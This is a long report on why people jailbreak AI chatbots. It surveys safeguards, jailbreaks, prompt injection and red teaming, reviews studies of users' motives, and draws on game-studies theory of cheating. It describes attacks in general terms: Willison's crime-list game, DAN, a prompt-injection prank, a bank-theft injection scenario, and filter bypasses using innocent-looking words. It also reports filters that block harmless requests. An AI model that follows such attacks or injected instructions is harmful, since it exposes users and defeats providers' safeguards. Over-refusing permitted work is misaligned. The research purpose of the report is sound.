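# Playful adversarial users: why people jailbreak AI chatbots and what research on games can explain

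## What jailbreaking is and who does it

Jailbreaking a chatbot means writing an input that makes it produce something its developer has tried to prevent. Some people have done this for fun almost since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Within a week, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) invited his blog readers to play a jailbreaking game in a post titled *A new AI game*. The player starts a new conversation with the line "Give me ideas for crimes to do". ChatGPT declines and recommends talking to a friend or a professional. The player then has to persuade it to supply a detailed list of crimes. Willison wrote that the game had him howling with laughter.

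The game had a set opening, a goal and real resistance. The player deliberately accepted a handicap by starting with a blunt request for crimes. ChatGPT treats earlier messages as context for later ones, and Willison found that this opening made the model much harder to trick. Someone who needed the list would not begin that way, and Willison had no use for the list itself. While he was drafting the post, GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' text as they type, suggested crimes without any coaxing, ending with a plan to steal a car, drive it into a building, steal the building and sell it. He joked that Copilot might be a better choice for anyone who really wanted ideas. ChatGPT's refusals made it worth playing against, and Willison took the fact that "this game works as a game at all" as a sign of how much work OpenAI had put into them.

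### Safeguards

A safeguard is anything that keeps an AI system from giving certain outputs. Willison was playing against a trained refusal. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further on conversations that show how it should answer, including when it should decline. This gives the model a strong tendency to refuse but doesn't guarantee that it will. Willison argued that nobody can teach such a model never to list crimes, because it only predicts the next word.

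Providers have since put filters around their models. A common kind is the classifier, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers during a conversation and blocks those that look dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation touches on cybersecurity or on biology and chemistry. If it does, a second model compares the answer with a list of threats and can stop it. The two larger models in the GPT-5.6 family also have a monitor that tracks the model's internal activity and can pause an answer partway through.

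The remaining safeguards act on the account. A provider can look for patterns across many conversations and then warn, suspend or ban the user. It can also restrict some users without removing them. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Someone who gets past a model's trained refusal may still be blocked by a filter, and may later lose the account.

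### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and red teaming

The word "jailbreak" comes from iPhone owners, who used it for getting around Apple's restrictions to install their own apps. In AI, it covers bypasses that vary widely in scope and seriousness. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock only answers that a filter was blocking as a precaution, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behavior, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviors. A headline about a "jailbroken" model could refer to any of the three.

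Prompt injection is a neighboring problem in which the user is usually the victim. An attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read on somebody else's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025), Willison quotes an everyday example from the security team at the browser maker Brave. A person who is logged in to a bank asks an AI-powered browser to summarize a Reddit post, and an attacker becomes able to steal money. The terminology is not settled, though. OpenAI also speaks of "direct" prompt injection, in which users themselves try to override a developer's instructions to the model, and this is hard to distinguish from some jailbreaking.

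Prompt injection can also be a prank. In 2023, Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, planted a false detail on his own web page. Within a day or two, Microsoft's Bing chatbot said that his friends included Roko's Basilisk, the vengeful AI from a well-known thought experiment.

Red teaming is attacking a system to find its weaknesses, with the owner's consent or for the public's benefit. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, does this for large AI companies. According to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI staff pose as attackers and try to extract answers that the company's policies forbid. Anthropic reported that government, private and in-house testers spent thousands of hours on the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 before its release in June 2026. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal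 jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A red teamer and a hobbyist may type exactly the same prompt and differ only in permission and purpose.

### Five kinds of user

A playful adversarial user knows that there is a limit, tries to get past it, and values the attempt more than the output. A rough test for the last of these is to ask whether the person would still bother if the chatbot simply answered. Willison's game, for example, depended on there being a limit to get past.

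As a 22-year-old computer science student, Alex Albert ran Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors shared jailbreaks and voted on how well they worked. In *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, the Bloomberg reporter Rachel Metz (2023) writes that he compared getting a forbidden answer to unlocking the next level of a video game. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that much of what she saw was "playful hacker behavior" and traced it to the people who tricked telephone networks in the 1950s. She added that others could use the same tricks for less playful purposes.

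A jailbreak can meet the three conditions and still produce dangerous output. Albert's trophies included directions for building weapons, and a person who wants such a text only as proof of having won can still leave it where others will find it. The conditions also describe an act better than they describe a person's character. Albert also used jailbreaks to get imitations of Ernest Hemingway, and in those cases he wanted the prose itself. ChatGPT would write the imitations without a jailbreak, but he thought the jailbroken versions sounded more like Hemingway.

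Other users run into a safeguard while doing something ordinary. Filters sometimes block harmless requests, in some cases by design. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic later explained that it had also launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter to avoid delaying the release, then spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules to let harmless uses through. OpenAI's filters for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models, and the company acknowledges that this creates friction for harmless users. A programmer whose debugging request is blocked may rephrase it five times. This can look like probing in a log, but the programmer may not know that there is a limit and would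 rather not run into it again.

Some people jailbreak chatbots because they want to enjoy the forbidden content itself. Providers restrict sexual material and gore, for instance, and some adults want to read it in private, with no thought of harming anybody. Like playful users, they know about the limit and work to get past it, but unlike playful users, they would happily skip the struggle. The two groups are easy to confuse because both might say that they do it "for entertainment". *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations*, a 2024 overview, lists obtaining blocked content, malice and entertainment as three reasons for jailbreaking. Under entertainment it includes the wish to make a model say things it normally would not, which could mean enjoying the trick or enjoying the text.

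Paid testers do the same work under contract or for a reward. They differ from other jailbreakers because the system's owner has asked for the attack and will receive the result. Many surely enjoy the work, and a hobbyist can become a tester by filling in a form. Since mid-2026, for example, Anthropic has taken reports of possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with independent security researchers.

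A malicious user tries to defeat a safeguard to get output they can use to harm others, and one answer is rarely enough. OpenAI expects that a person trying to build a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, and that a serious cyberattack would take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. By contrast, somebody playing Willison's game can stop at the first success, although a playful user on a winning streak may keep going.

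The size of each group is much less certain than its definition. Jailbreaking is a social activity of some size. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) cites an earlier study that identified 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of UK users, found that people gave entertainment and exploring boundaries as reasons for jailbreaking, each about as often as getting specific information, so play is not a marginal motive.

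### The contest in late 2026

Safeguards are much stronger than they were when Willison wrote that jailbreaking was "pretty easy the moment you apply human imagination". AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, testing each with requests related to biological misuse. Breaking the earlier one took an expert ten minutes with a publicly known trick, while the later one took more than seven hours and a new technique. Safeguards have improved further since then. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

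Jailbreaking is still possible despite these defences. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by the end of 2025, and its experts found another in the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Protection also varies by subject. Biology is among the best defended, and AISI found that safeguards against other kinds of request were often much easier to bypass. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are even less protected, because a user can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off the filters. Anthropic now says that full robustness is probably impossible for any model, which is close to what Willison guessed in 2022.

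People continue to publish jailbreaks, often within days of a major release. Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026. Three days later, Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reported that a security researcher had beaten its filters in under 48 hours. The security writer Bruce Schneier shared similar news in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026). According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic denied that one hacker's announced jailbreak was a real one. There was no agreed scale of severity, so both sides could use the word as they liked.

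Researchers at Amazon got Anthropic's Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on the model on June 12. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until July 1. Its own tests later showed that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and it classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported up to then as minor, though it is not a neutral judge of that. It also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but the classifier flags more harmless requests from programmers doing routine coding.

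### Where motive matters

Providers have to decide whom to plan for and whom to test with, and both decisions depend on who is behind a jailbreak and why. OpenAI designs its cyber safeguards around states, terrorist groups, criminal operations and small groups of moderately skilled attackers. A student collecting funny answers is not on that list, but may set off the same filters. In testing, a public contest may attract people who enjoy puzzles without showing what a patient criminal would try.

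Companies also have to decide how to respond to jailbreaking. In 2023, an OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company encourages people to push the limits of its models, but also that it warns, suspends or bans those who keep sending prompts that violate its policies. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had called "democratized red teaming" one reason for releasing the models. A playful user who keeps trying to jailbreak a model falls under both policies, so the company has to choose which one to apply.

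## What users say about why they test a chatbot's limits

By the summer of 2024, roughly one in ten UK adults had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused to, and many had more than one reason for trying.

This estimate comes from *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, a survey by Kathrin Grosse and Nico Ebert. The other main studies of motive start with people who already talk about chatbots online. They have more to say about why they test a chatbot's limits, but they are less typical of ordinary users.

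### A survey of ordinary users

Grosse and Ebert recruited their respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In June and July 2024 they screened 3,270 UK adults, a sample that closely matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity. They invited the 1,166 people (35.7%) who used a chatbot at least once a week to take a five-minute survey. After excluding people who failed a quality check, rushed, or turned out not to use chatbots, they had 906 sets of answers.

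Many people who jailbreak a chatbot wouldn't call it that, so the researchers asked about it in steps. They first asked whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused to answer a question or do a task. This had happened at least once to 351 people and never to 483. The researchers then asked whether people had ever tried to make the chatbot output something it had at first refused. In response, 107 people said no, 114 had tried once and 117 had tried several times. About two-thirds of those who had noticed a refusal had therefore tried to get past one.

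The paper gives the share of jailbreakers as a quarter in some places and 28% in others. Both figures come from the same 231 people, divided by different totals. The lower figure is 25.5% of all 906 respondents, and the higher is 27.7% of the 834 who have a recorded answer to the opening question about refusals. The lower figure includes the other 72 as people who never tried, and the higher one excludes them.

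Both figures describe weekly users. Multiplying them by the 35.7% of adults who used a chatbot weekly gives between 9% and 10% of all UK adults. This assumes that nobody who used chatbots less often had ever tried, so the true share in 2024 was probably a little higher. The researchers did not ask whether the attempts worked.

Those who had tried could choose several reasons from a short list. "To explore capabilities and/or explore boundaries" drew 129 people, "Fun or entertainment" 121 and "To obtain desired information" 120. Two people wrote in something else. All three reasons applied to 38 people and two of them to 65, which leaves 126 with a single reason. (The paper gives 191 for this last group, but that number appears to include the people with two reasons.)

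These totals also give a rough estimate of how many people were only playing. If 229 people chose at least one listed reason and 120 of them wanted information, the other 109 chose only fun, exploration or both. That is nearly half of everyone who had tried, and between 4% and 5% of UK adults. Some of those who wanted information were surely playing too, since people can enjoy trying to get an answer they want.

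The estimate is imprecise because the survey's answer options were broad. Exploring "capabilities and/or boundaries" could mean learning what a new product is good for or trying to break it. "Desired information" covers both a gardener asking about a toxic weedkiller and someone planning a poisoning. Someone who got an answer by rewording a blocked question just once also counts as a jailbreaker. Grosse and Ebert wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would be a better description in most cases.

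The researchers started with a list of two reasons. Volunteers who tried out a draft of the questionnaire suggested adding the testing of boundaries, which became the most popular answer. Other reasons might also have been popular if they had been listed, and the two written answers may be examples. One person was writing a book with AI help and needed a gory scene. The other "knew that it had interpreted my input incorrectly" and felt they were doing nothing wrong.

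People who jailbreak are hard to identify by background. Women made up 42% of the sample but only 26% of those who had tried jailbreaking, and people who rated themselves as skilled with chatbots tried it more often. But when the researchers analyzed these and other traits together in a statistical model, none reliably predicted who would jailbreak. Motives also did not differ significantly by age, gender or skill.

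### Early enthusiasts in their own words

When users tick a box marked "fun", we learn little about what they enjoy. The best source on that is a set of interviews from the first weeks of ChatGPT. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, for almost an hour each on average. They started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each to suggest others. The group included researchers, a game designer, an artist and someone who did inventory at a weed farm. The interviewees had no agreed name for what they were doing. Six called it "prompt engineering", three called it "gaming" and only two called it "jailbreaking".

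Inie and colleagues distinguish a person's goal from their motivation. A goal is a future outcome that a person can work toward and measure, such as getting a model to give a recipe for methamphetamine. A motivation is the accumulated past experience that makes someone want to reach the goal. Several goals in the interviews were ready-made games with a known objective, such as making a model suggest cannibalism or explain how to raise the dead. Two people can share a goal like this while one is enjoying a puzzle and the other is building a portfolio, so a provider that sees the goal in a request still has to guess the motivation.

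People are intrinsically motivated when they do something because it interests them or they enjoy it, and extrinsically motivated when they do it for a reward or some other result. Most of the 28 people were mainly intrinsically motivated and attacked models in their own time.

One intrinsic motive was curiosity. A participant described starting with a question such as "would it do this?" and then falling into a "trance state" of trial and error. They could spend an hour or two on something they had never really meant to try.

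Fun was an even more common reason, given by more than half of the group. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" one participant said. Another wanted a fight scene between Drax and Tom Bombadil, a character from *The Lord of the Rings*. When that didn't work, the participant asked for a story in which the two sat down in the woods to discuss their inner feelings, and it ended with manly hugs. The participant found this result more entertaining, whereas someone who needed working malware would not have been satisfied with a substitute. In the researchers' terms, the participant's goal failed but the motivation was satisfied.

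The third intrinsic motive was concern. Many participants worried about what companies were releasing and wanted people to see how easily the safeguards could be bypassed. One wanted to counter the impression that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had the technology under control. These users don't fit neatly into a division between play and malice, because they care about the output as evidence but don't plan to hurt anyone with it. Their work is close to red teaming for the public's benefit, although no company has asked for it.

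The extrinsic motives were work and social credit. Some participants attacked models for a living, and others hoped to. "I want somebody to hire me to do this," one said. Another posted a version of "Baby Got Back" that ChatGPT had written in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw it. For a participant who used to perform improvised comedy, publishing a result and bantering with the people who responded were part of the play, so an audience can be part of the game as well as a reward.

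*Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building*, Pero's article for the magazine Inverse, also includes an example of social credit as a motive. One Reddit user said he had written his own version of DAN, a famous series of ChatGPT jailbreaks, partly to "join the leagues" of its creators, and called jailbreaking "almost like a hobby". A 16-year-old in India said, "It's just fun. I want to see what the results will be."

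Since those first weeks, testing chatbots for work has grown into a profession. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design or reuse collections of prompts for testing language models. Their reasons ranged from studying jailbreaks that were already circulating to filling technical or regulatory gaps. These reasons are very different from a hobbyist's trance state, so neither group's motives should be inferred from a sample of the other.

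None of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed described wanting to do harm, but this is weak evidence that jailbreakers are harmless. The researchers looked for people who posted their attacks openly, which someone planning a crime has good reason to avoid. They also made non-malicious intent one of the five defining features of the activity they were studying, which excluded malicious jailbreakers by definition. They acknowledge that participants were unlikely to confess to anything illegal.

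Inie and colleagues used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation out of interviews and stops when new interviews add little. They did not aim to measure how common each motive was. The method suits a scene that was tiny at the time; one participant estimated "maybe at most like a dozen people on Twitter". But the sample exaggerates some features of that scene. Twenty-four of the 28 participants were men, partly because only four of the twelve people the researchers approached who were not men agreed to talk. The UK survey also found a gender gap, but a much smaller one.

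### What people posted

Interviews depend on what people will tell a stranger. Forum posts avoid this problem because their writers had no researcher in mind. For *Interrogating AI*, Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng (2025) randomly sampled 372 posts from Reddit's ChatGPT forum, all written before the chatbot's restrictions tightened on January 9, 2023. In 201 of them (54%), people were playing, meaning that they sought nothing from ChatGPT beyond the experience of interacting with it. Only 47 posts described practical uses, and the remaining 124 discussed the product without describing a use. The researchers sorted the playful posts into six types, and a post could belong to more than one, so the counts add up to more than 201.

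| Type | Posts | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflecting | 62 | Asks for the chatbot's "opinions" | How does it see the future of humans and AI? |
| Jesting | 49 | Trades jokes and nonsense | A news report on a World Cup held on the moon |
| Imitating | 44 | Has the chatbot play a part | A cat's cover letter and résumé |
| Challenging | 37 | Tests what the chatbot is able to do | Is 27 a prime number? (It said yes.) |
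| Tricking | 27 | Tries to deceive it, mostly to get past restrictions | A hate letter addressed to OpenAI |
| Contriving | 11 | Asks for something new | A color that doesn't exist yet |

Tricking, the type that matches jailbreaking, accounts for 13% of the playful posts from ChatGPT's first weeks. The most similar type is challenging, in which the user also wants the chatbot to fail, but at arithmetic or spelling, where there is no rule to break. Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng connect both types with "hard fun", a term from game research for the pleasure of overcoming obstacles. Some players may see a safeguard as another obstacle to overcome. The types also overlap. For example, the researchers classified one exchange as reflecting even though the user pressed ChatGPT to name the most "logical" religion until it stopped evading the question and answered.

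The 13% figure is probably too low. The researchers replaced any post marked not safe for work with the next one by date, and the posts they removed were likely to include sexual or violent jailbreaks. They also ended the sample before the January update because that update limited playful exploration, so users in the sample had fewer restrictions to get around.

The researchers also had to infer each person's intention from the post and its comments. One user asked how to make a weapon and said it was for a film scene. The researchers counted this as a trick, which it probably was, but a screenwriter could have made the same request.

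In *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022) analyzed 639 screenshots from a South Korean forum. The screenshots showed conversations from the first eight days of January 2021 with Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a female college student in her twenties. In about half of them (49%), the researchers saw no sign that the user was testing anything. Another 18% showed technical tests, such as repeating a sentence or checking what Luda remembered. In 11%, users tried to draw out opinions on controversial issues. In 8%, they used hate speech or harassment to see how Luda would react, and in 3% they tried to get private information.

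Cho and colleagues call the remaining 10% "dating sim or taming". These users tried to satisfy a sexual desire by dating Luda, making it submissive or steering the conversation in a particular direction. Some people on the forum drew out sexual replies with innocent-looking words that the chatbot's safety system did not catch. It is hard to say how playful taming was. The users wanted the replies themselves, which suggests that they would have preferred to get them without effort. But taming requires some resistance, so the resistance may have been part of the appeal.

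Three researchers labeled every screenshot, using the post's title as a further clue to its purpose, but agreed only moderately. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.60 for purpose and 0.56 for taming. A romantic conversation, for example, could be an attempt at taming, but it didn't have to be. In some of the ugliest exchanges, Luda brought up the offensive subject and the user was astonished. The sample is also friendlier than the forum later became, because the researchers stopped collecting screenshots just before an influx of trolls.

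### Wanting what the chatbot withholds

Like Luda's suitors, the people in the UK survey who wanted "desired information" were after the chatbot's output. Newer research shows more clearly what such people want and what annoys them.

Many users test a chatbot's limits because they want it to produce fiction, often sexual fiction. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) studied 2,078 Reddit posts about Character.AI, where people create characters and chat with them. Some users complained that characters turned sexual without invitation, but far more complained that filters were too restrictive. The filters cut off replies halfway, sometimes at the climax of a story. Users also found them inconsistent, since characters could still make degrading remarks about gender or disability, and many believed that filtering had made the characters duller.

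Some of these users asked for help with jailbreaking, and others showed off their successes. One admirer replied, "Wow that is amazing, how did you get it past the filter?" Someone who started out wanting a love scene could end up with a reputation for beating filters. Kieserman and colleagues don't report how many posts were about jailbreaking, so the posts are evidence that this motive exists, but not of how common it is. They also presume that the filters were there because so many users were minors. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would ban minors. A teenager and an adult may have the same reason for getting around such a filter, but the case for stopping the teenager is much stronger.

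Altman's explanation of jailbreaking fits these users well. In an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, which Pero quotes, he recalled working on jailbreaking an iPhone as a child and thinking it was "so cool". He said people jailbreak ChatGPT because OpenAI hasn't yet worked out how to give them enough control, and that the more it solves that problem, "the less need there will be for jailbreaking". This should hold for the frustrated novelist with the gory scene, but not for people who enjoy the resistance, because they can look for another rule to break when one is removed. The two groups should therefore react differently when a provider relaxes a restriction, which would help tell them apart, but none of these researchers followed users through such a change.

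Irritation is a separate motive from wanting the content, although one often leads to the other. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared five kinds of response, from flat refusal to full compliance, and recorded how blocked, disappointed or annoyed each left people feeling. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarizes several such studies as showing that people tend to find brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that explain or redirect. According to earlier work cited in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people liked explained refusals better than direct ones but still preferred to get what they had asked for.

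A considerate refusal may therefore leave someone less annoyed but just as keen to try again. People probably vary in how they react. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* raises the possibility that refusals, especially repeated ones, bother people more if they particularly dislike leaving a question unresolved. But these experiments measured how people feel after a refusal, not what they do next. The evidence that annoyance leads to jailbreaking is mostly anecdotal, such as the account of the survey respondent who knew that the chatbot had misunderstood. The pattern is at least familiar, since video game players told the media scholar Mia Consalvo that being stuck was one of their reasons for cheating.

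Other users object to the restrictions on principle. The Reddit user who wrote his own version of DAN told Pero that jailbreaking is a response to "needless, over-the-top censorship by OpenAI". In the posts that Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng collected, one user had ChatGPT write an email to OpenAI about how its new filters were damaging the chatbot's potential, which was both a protest and a joke. The complaint is sometimes fair. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* cites research from 2026 in which models declined to help people evade rules even when the rules were unjust or absurd. But opposition to censorship is also a more flattering reason to give than boredom. The Reddit user gave the hobby, his standing among other jailbreakers and the protest as reasons in the same interview, and an outsider can't tell which came first.

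A refusal might also create the desire for an answer. Psychologists use the term reactance for the urge to win back a freedom that seems under threat, which can make the forbidden option more attractive. Someone with only a passing interest in lock-picking may become more curious when a chatbot declines to discuss it. A frustrated user, by contrast, wanted the answer all along, and a playful user wants the contest rather than the answer. Users with any of these motives may respond to a refusal by rewording the same prompt.

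An experiment could separate reactance, frustration and play as motives. Researchers could ask people how much they want an answer, have a chatbot refuse to give it, ask them again how much they want it, and then have the chatbot provide it. People motivated by reactance should want the answer more after the refusal and less once they are free to have it. Frustrated users should want it about equally before and after the refusal, and be relieved to get it. Players should be a little disappointed that the contest is over.

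*Polite But Boring?* (2026), the closest research so far, measured reactance to a chatbot's advice rather than to its refusals. Participants pretended that they had decided on something unwise, such as a very salty meal, and the chatbot commented on the choice in one of three styles. Refusals probably produce more reactance, because people can ignore advice but a refusal takes an option away, at least until they find a way around it, though this is a guess. In the UK survey, two-thirds of the people who had noticed a refusal tried to get past one. Reactance could explain this, but they could equally have still wanted what they had asked for.

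There is little evidence about prizes as a motive. Grosse and Ebert did not offer them as a possible reason, and when Inie and colleagues' participants brought up money, they talked about jobs. In HackAPrompt, a global competition that Inie and colleagues describe, entrants nearly always had to make a model print the sentence "I have been PWNED". Nobody has any use for that sentence, so the entrants were not after the content. They could still have entered for the winnings, the puzzle or the glory, and we can't infer their motives from the goal because the organizers set it.

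### What self-report can and cannot show

There are a lot of playful adversarial users, who test chatbots for fun and out of curiosity. Fun and curiosity are feelings, so there is no better way to learn about them than to ask. People mentioned both in long interviews, in an anonymous survey and to a journalist, and researchers recognized both in forum posts. These methods have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to have all pointed to the same motives by mistake.

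The same methods are nearly useless for counting malicious users. People who mean harm have good reason to hide it, and the survey reached only 231 people who had tried to get past a refusal. If Grosse and Ebert had asked all of them about harmful intentions and every one had truthfully denied having any, the real share of malicious jailbreakers could still have been as high as 1.3%, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. If a tenth of adults try to get past refusals, that would be more than one adult in a thousand. A survey of this size can show that malice is uncommon among people who test a chatbot's limits, but it would take a far larger one to show that malice is rare enough to ignore.

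Self-report also oversimplifies motives. The survey respondents had to recall attempts that might have been months old and fit them into three categories, but a single session can begin with annoyance at a refusal, turn into a game and end with a screenshot for friends. People don't always examine their reasons either. When Pero asked the 16-year-old whether he minded that a chatbot could explain bomb-making, he said that asking out of curiosity was fine. He then began to say what would happen if somebody built a bomb, but trailed off.

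The evidence is also getting old. The Luda screenshots date from 2021, the interviews and the ChatGPT posts from the winter of 2022–23, and the survey from mid-2024. Safeguards have become much harder to beat since then, at least on the most dangerous subjects. Casual players may have given up or moved to easier targets, which would leave a larger share of determined people among those still trying. Or the added difficulty may have attracted better players. Researchers would need a new survey to find out. They should also use it to ask people whether they would have bothered if the chatbot had simply answered, since nobody has yet asked a large sample that question.

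## Cheating, exploits and transgressive play in game studies

People got around rules for fun long before chatbots existed, and game scholars have spent decades asking why. The behavior is puzzling because players accept a game's rules voluntarily, and often pay to play, but may then spend hours looking for ways around them.

### The magic circle and the spoilsport

The best-known idea in game studies comes from *Homo Ludens*, which the Dutch historian Johan Huizinga first published in Dutch in 1938. He argued that play takes place in an area that people have marked off from ordinary life, either physically, like a tennis court with painted lines, or only in their minds, like a carpet that two children agree is lava. He listed "the magic circle" as one example, alongside the card table, the stage, the temple and the court of justice. Later scholars used the phrase for the whole idea of a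 boundary within which play has its own rules.

Huizinga held that the rules of a game are absolute and that the slightest departure from them spoils the game. He also thought that play needs tension. Players want to achieve something difficult by their own efforts, but they have to keep to the rules however badly they want to succeed. Play therefore tests players' fairness as well as their courage and tenacity.

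Huizinga distinguishes cheats from spoilsports. A cheat, such as a poker player with an ace up his sleeve, breaks the rules while pretending to play. His trick works only if everyone else takes the game seriously, so he outwardly respects the magic circle. A spoilsport stops going along with the game, perhaps by announcing halfway through that the cards are only bits of cardboard. Huizinga noticed that groups are much more lenient toward cheats because, he argued, the spoilsport shows everybody how fragile their shared world was. He saw the same pattern in serious life, where hypocrites have generally had an easier time than heretics and conscientious objectors.

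Spoilsports may keep playing, and Huizinga observed that they sometimes start a new community with its own rules. He also saw a strong element of play in what outlaws, revolutionaries and members of secret societies do. Secrecy is part of the attraction, as when children enjoy a game more because outsiders aren't in on it. The feeling of being "apart together" can outlast the game, so people who meet for a few evenings of bridge can end up forming a club.

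### Suits and the unnecessary obstacle

The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In golf, for example, the easiest way to get the ball into the hole is to carry it there and drop it in, but golfers stand a few hundred yards away and hit it with a club.

Suits (1973) broke the idea down into four elements, which are a goal, the means of reaching it, rules, and an attitude. The goal is something that people can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. The rules forbid some of the more efficient means. The attitude, which Suits called "lusory" from the Latin word for game, is accepting the rules just because they make the activity possible. Runners show it when they stay on the track, although they could cut across the grass, for the sake of having a race. A commuter who walks around a locked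 park also takes a longer route, but has no choice and so isn't playing.

Strictly speaking, then, people who break the rules to reach the goal aren't playing the game at all. In *The Grasshopper*, a philosophical dialogue from 1978, Suits sorted them by what they still recognize. Mitchell, in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, quotes the passage in full. At a chessboard, Suits's four characters might behave like this:

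| | Recognizes the rules | Recognizes the goal | At the chessboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player | Yes | Yes | Tries to win with legal moves |
| Trifler | Yes | No | Uses legal moves to arrange the pieces in a pretty pattern |
| Cheat | No | Yes | Shifts a bishop while the opponent is looking away |
| Spoilsport | No | No | Tips over the board |

Huizinga's contrast leaves out triflers, who break no rules but can still ruin the game for an opponent who wants to play seriously.

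Suits also distinguished a game from its "institution", which includes the track, the finish line, the other runners and the spectators. Cheats and triflers still depend on the institution, while spoilsports have no use for either the game or its institution. A runner who secretly cuts across the grass wants the officials to declare them the winner, which means nothing unless the other runners have gone the long way around.

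The game scholar Jesper Juul objected that a game need not forbid the most efficient route, since organizers could always hold a race that allowed runners to cut across the grass. Mitchell replies that this would be a different, shorter race with its own prohibitions, since the runners still couldn't ride bicycles or set bear traps for one another. The reply is a good one, and it also shows that rules do more than take options away, because without some such limits there would be no race to win.

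### What players count as cheating

In a video game, the software enforces some rules, the manual suggests others and the players make up the rest, so people can disagree about whether anybody has cheated. The media scholar Mia Consalvo spent five years talking about this with players, developers and security experts. She also explored an online multiplayer game to see what people counted as cheating. According to a short review of her 2007 book, *Cheating*, she found that players and game-makers were still negotiating what was fair, and she did not work toward a single definition.

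The Strong, a museum of play, has summarized some of the positions she found. Purists think players should win on merit alone. They refuse to read guides or look up codes, and at most ask a friend for advice when they would otherwise give up. More relaxed players use strategy guides, and some argue that using a guide can't be cheating if the game's publisher approved it. The publisher Infocom sold a hint book for *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* in which the answers stayed invisible until the reader went over them with a special marker, so players could own the complete solution and reveal only as much as they wanted.

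Other players say that you can only cheat another person, not a computer. They see no harm in giving yourself endless lives in a single-player game, but they consider it unfair to run a script that plays an online game for you while you sleep, because other players have to put in the time themselves.

Players can also treat the code as the only rulebook, so that anything the software permits is fair. This standard is awkward because it allows tricks that a purist would call cheating, whether developers included them by accident or on purpose. In 1986, while adapting the arcade shooter *Gradius* for a Nintendo console, Kazuhisa Hashimoto added a sequence of button presses that gave him every power-up at once, to make testing easier. He forgot to take it out, and players found it. The "Konami Code" was then deliberately included in later games, such as *Contra*, where it gave players 30 lives.

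Consalvo (2006), in *Cheating Is Good for You*, gives four reasons why people cheat in games. By far the most common is that they are stuck and would otherwise stop playing. The next most common is that they want to play God, with all the weapons at once or an invincible bicycle. Others are bored and skip ahead, as they might flip to the last page of an annoying novel. Some want to be jerks, so they install an aimbot, which aims and shoots for them, or tap the data stream in an online poker game to see an opponent's cards.

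Only players who cheat to be jerks need someone else to suffer. Those who cheat for other reasons mostly want to get more from the game, or to keep playing when they find it disappointing. Consalvo concludes that cheating is often a sign of engagement.

She writes that "everybody cheats", but this is an impression from talking to a great many players, not a measurement. She ranks the motives without giving percentages. Any percentage would depend heavily on how cheating is defined. In the same group of players, nearly everyone may well have cheated if looking up one puzzle counts, but it could be only a small minority if cheating requires a victim.

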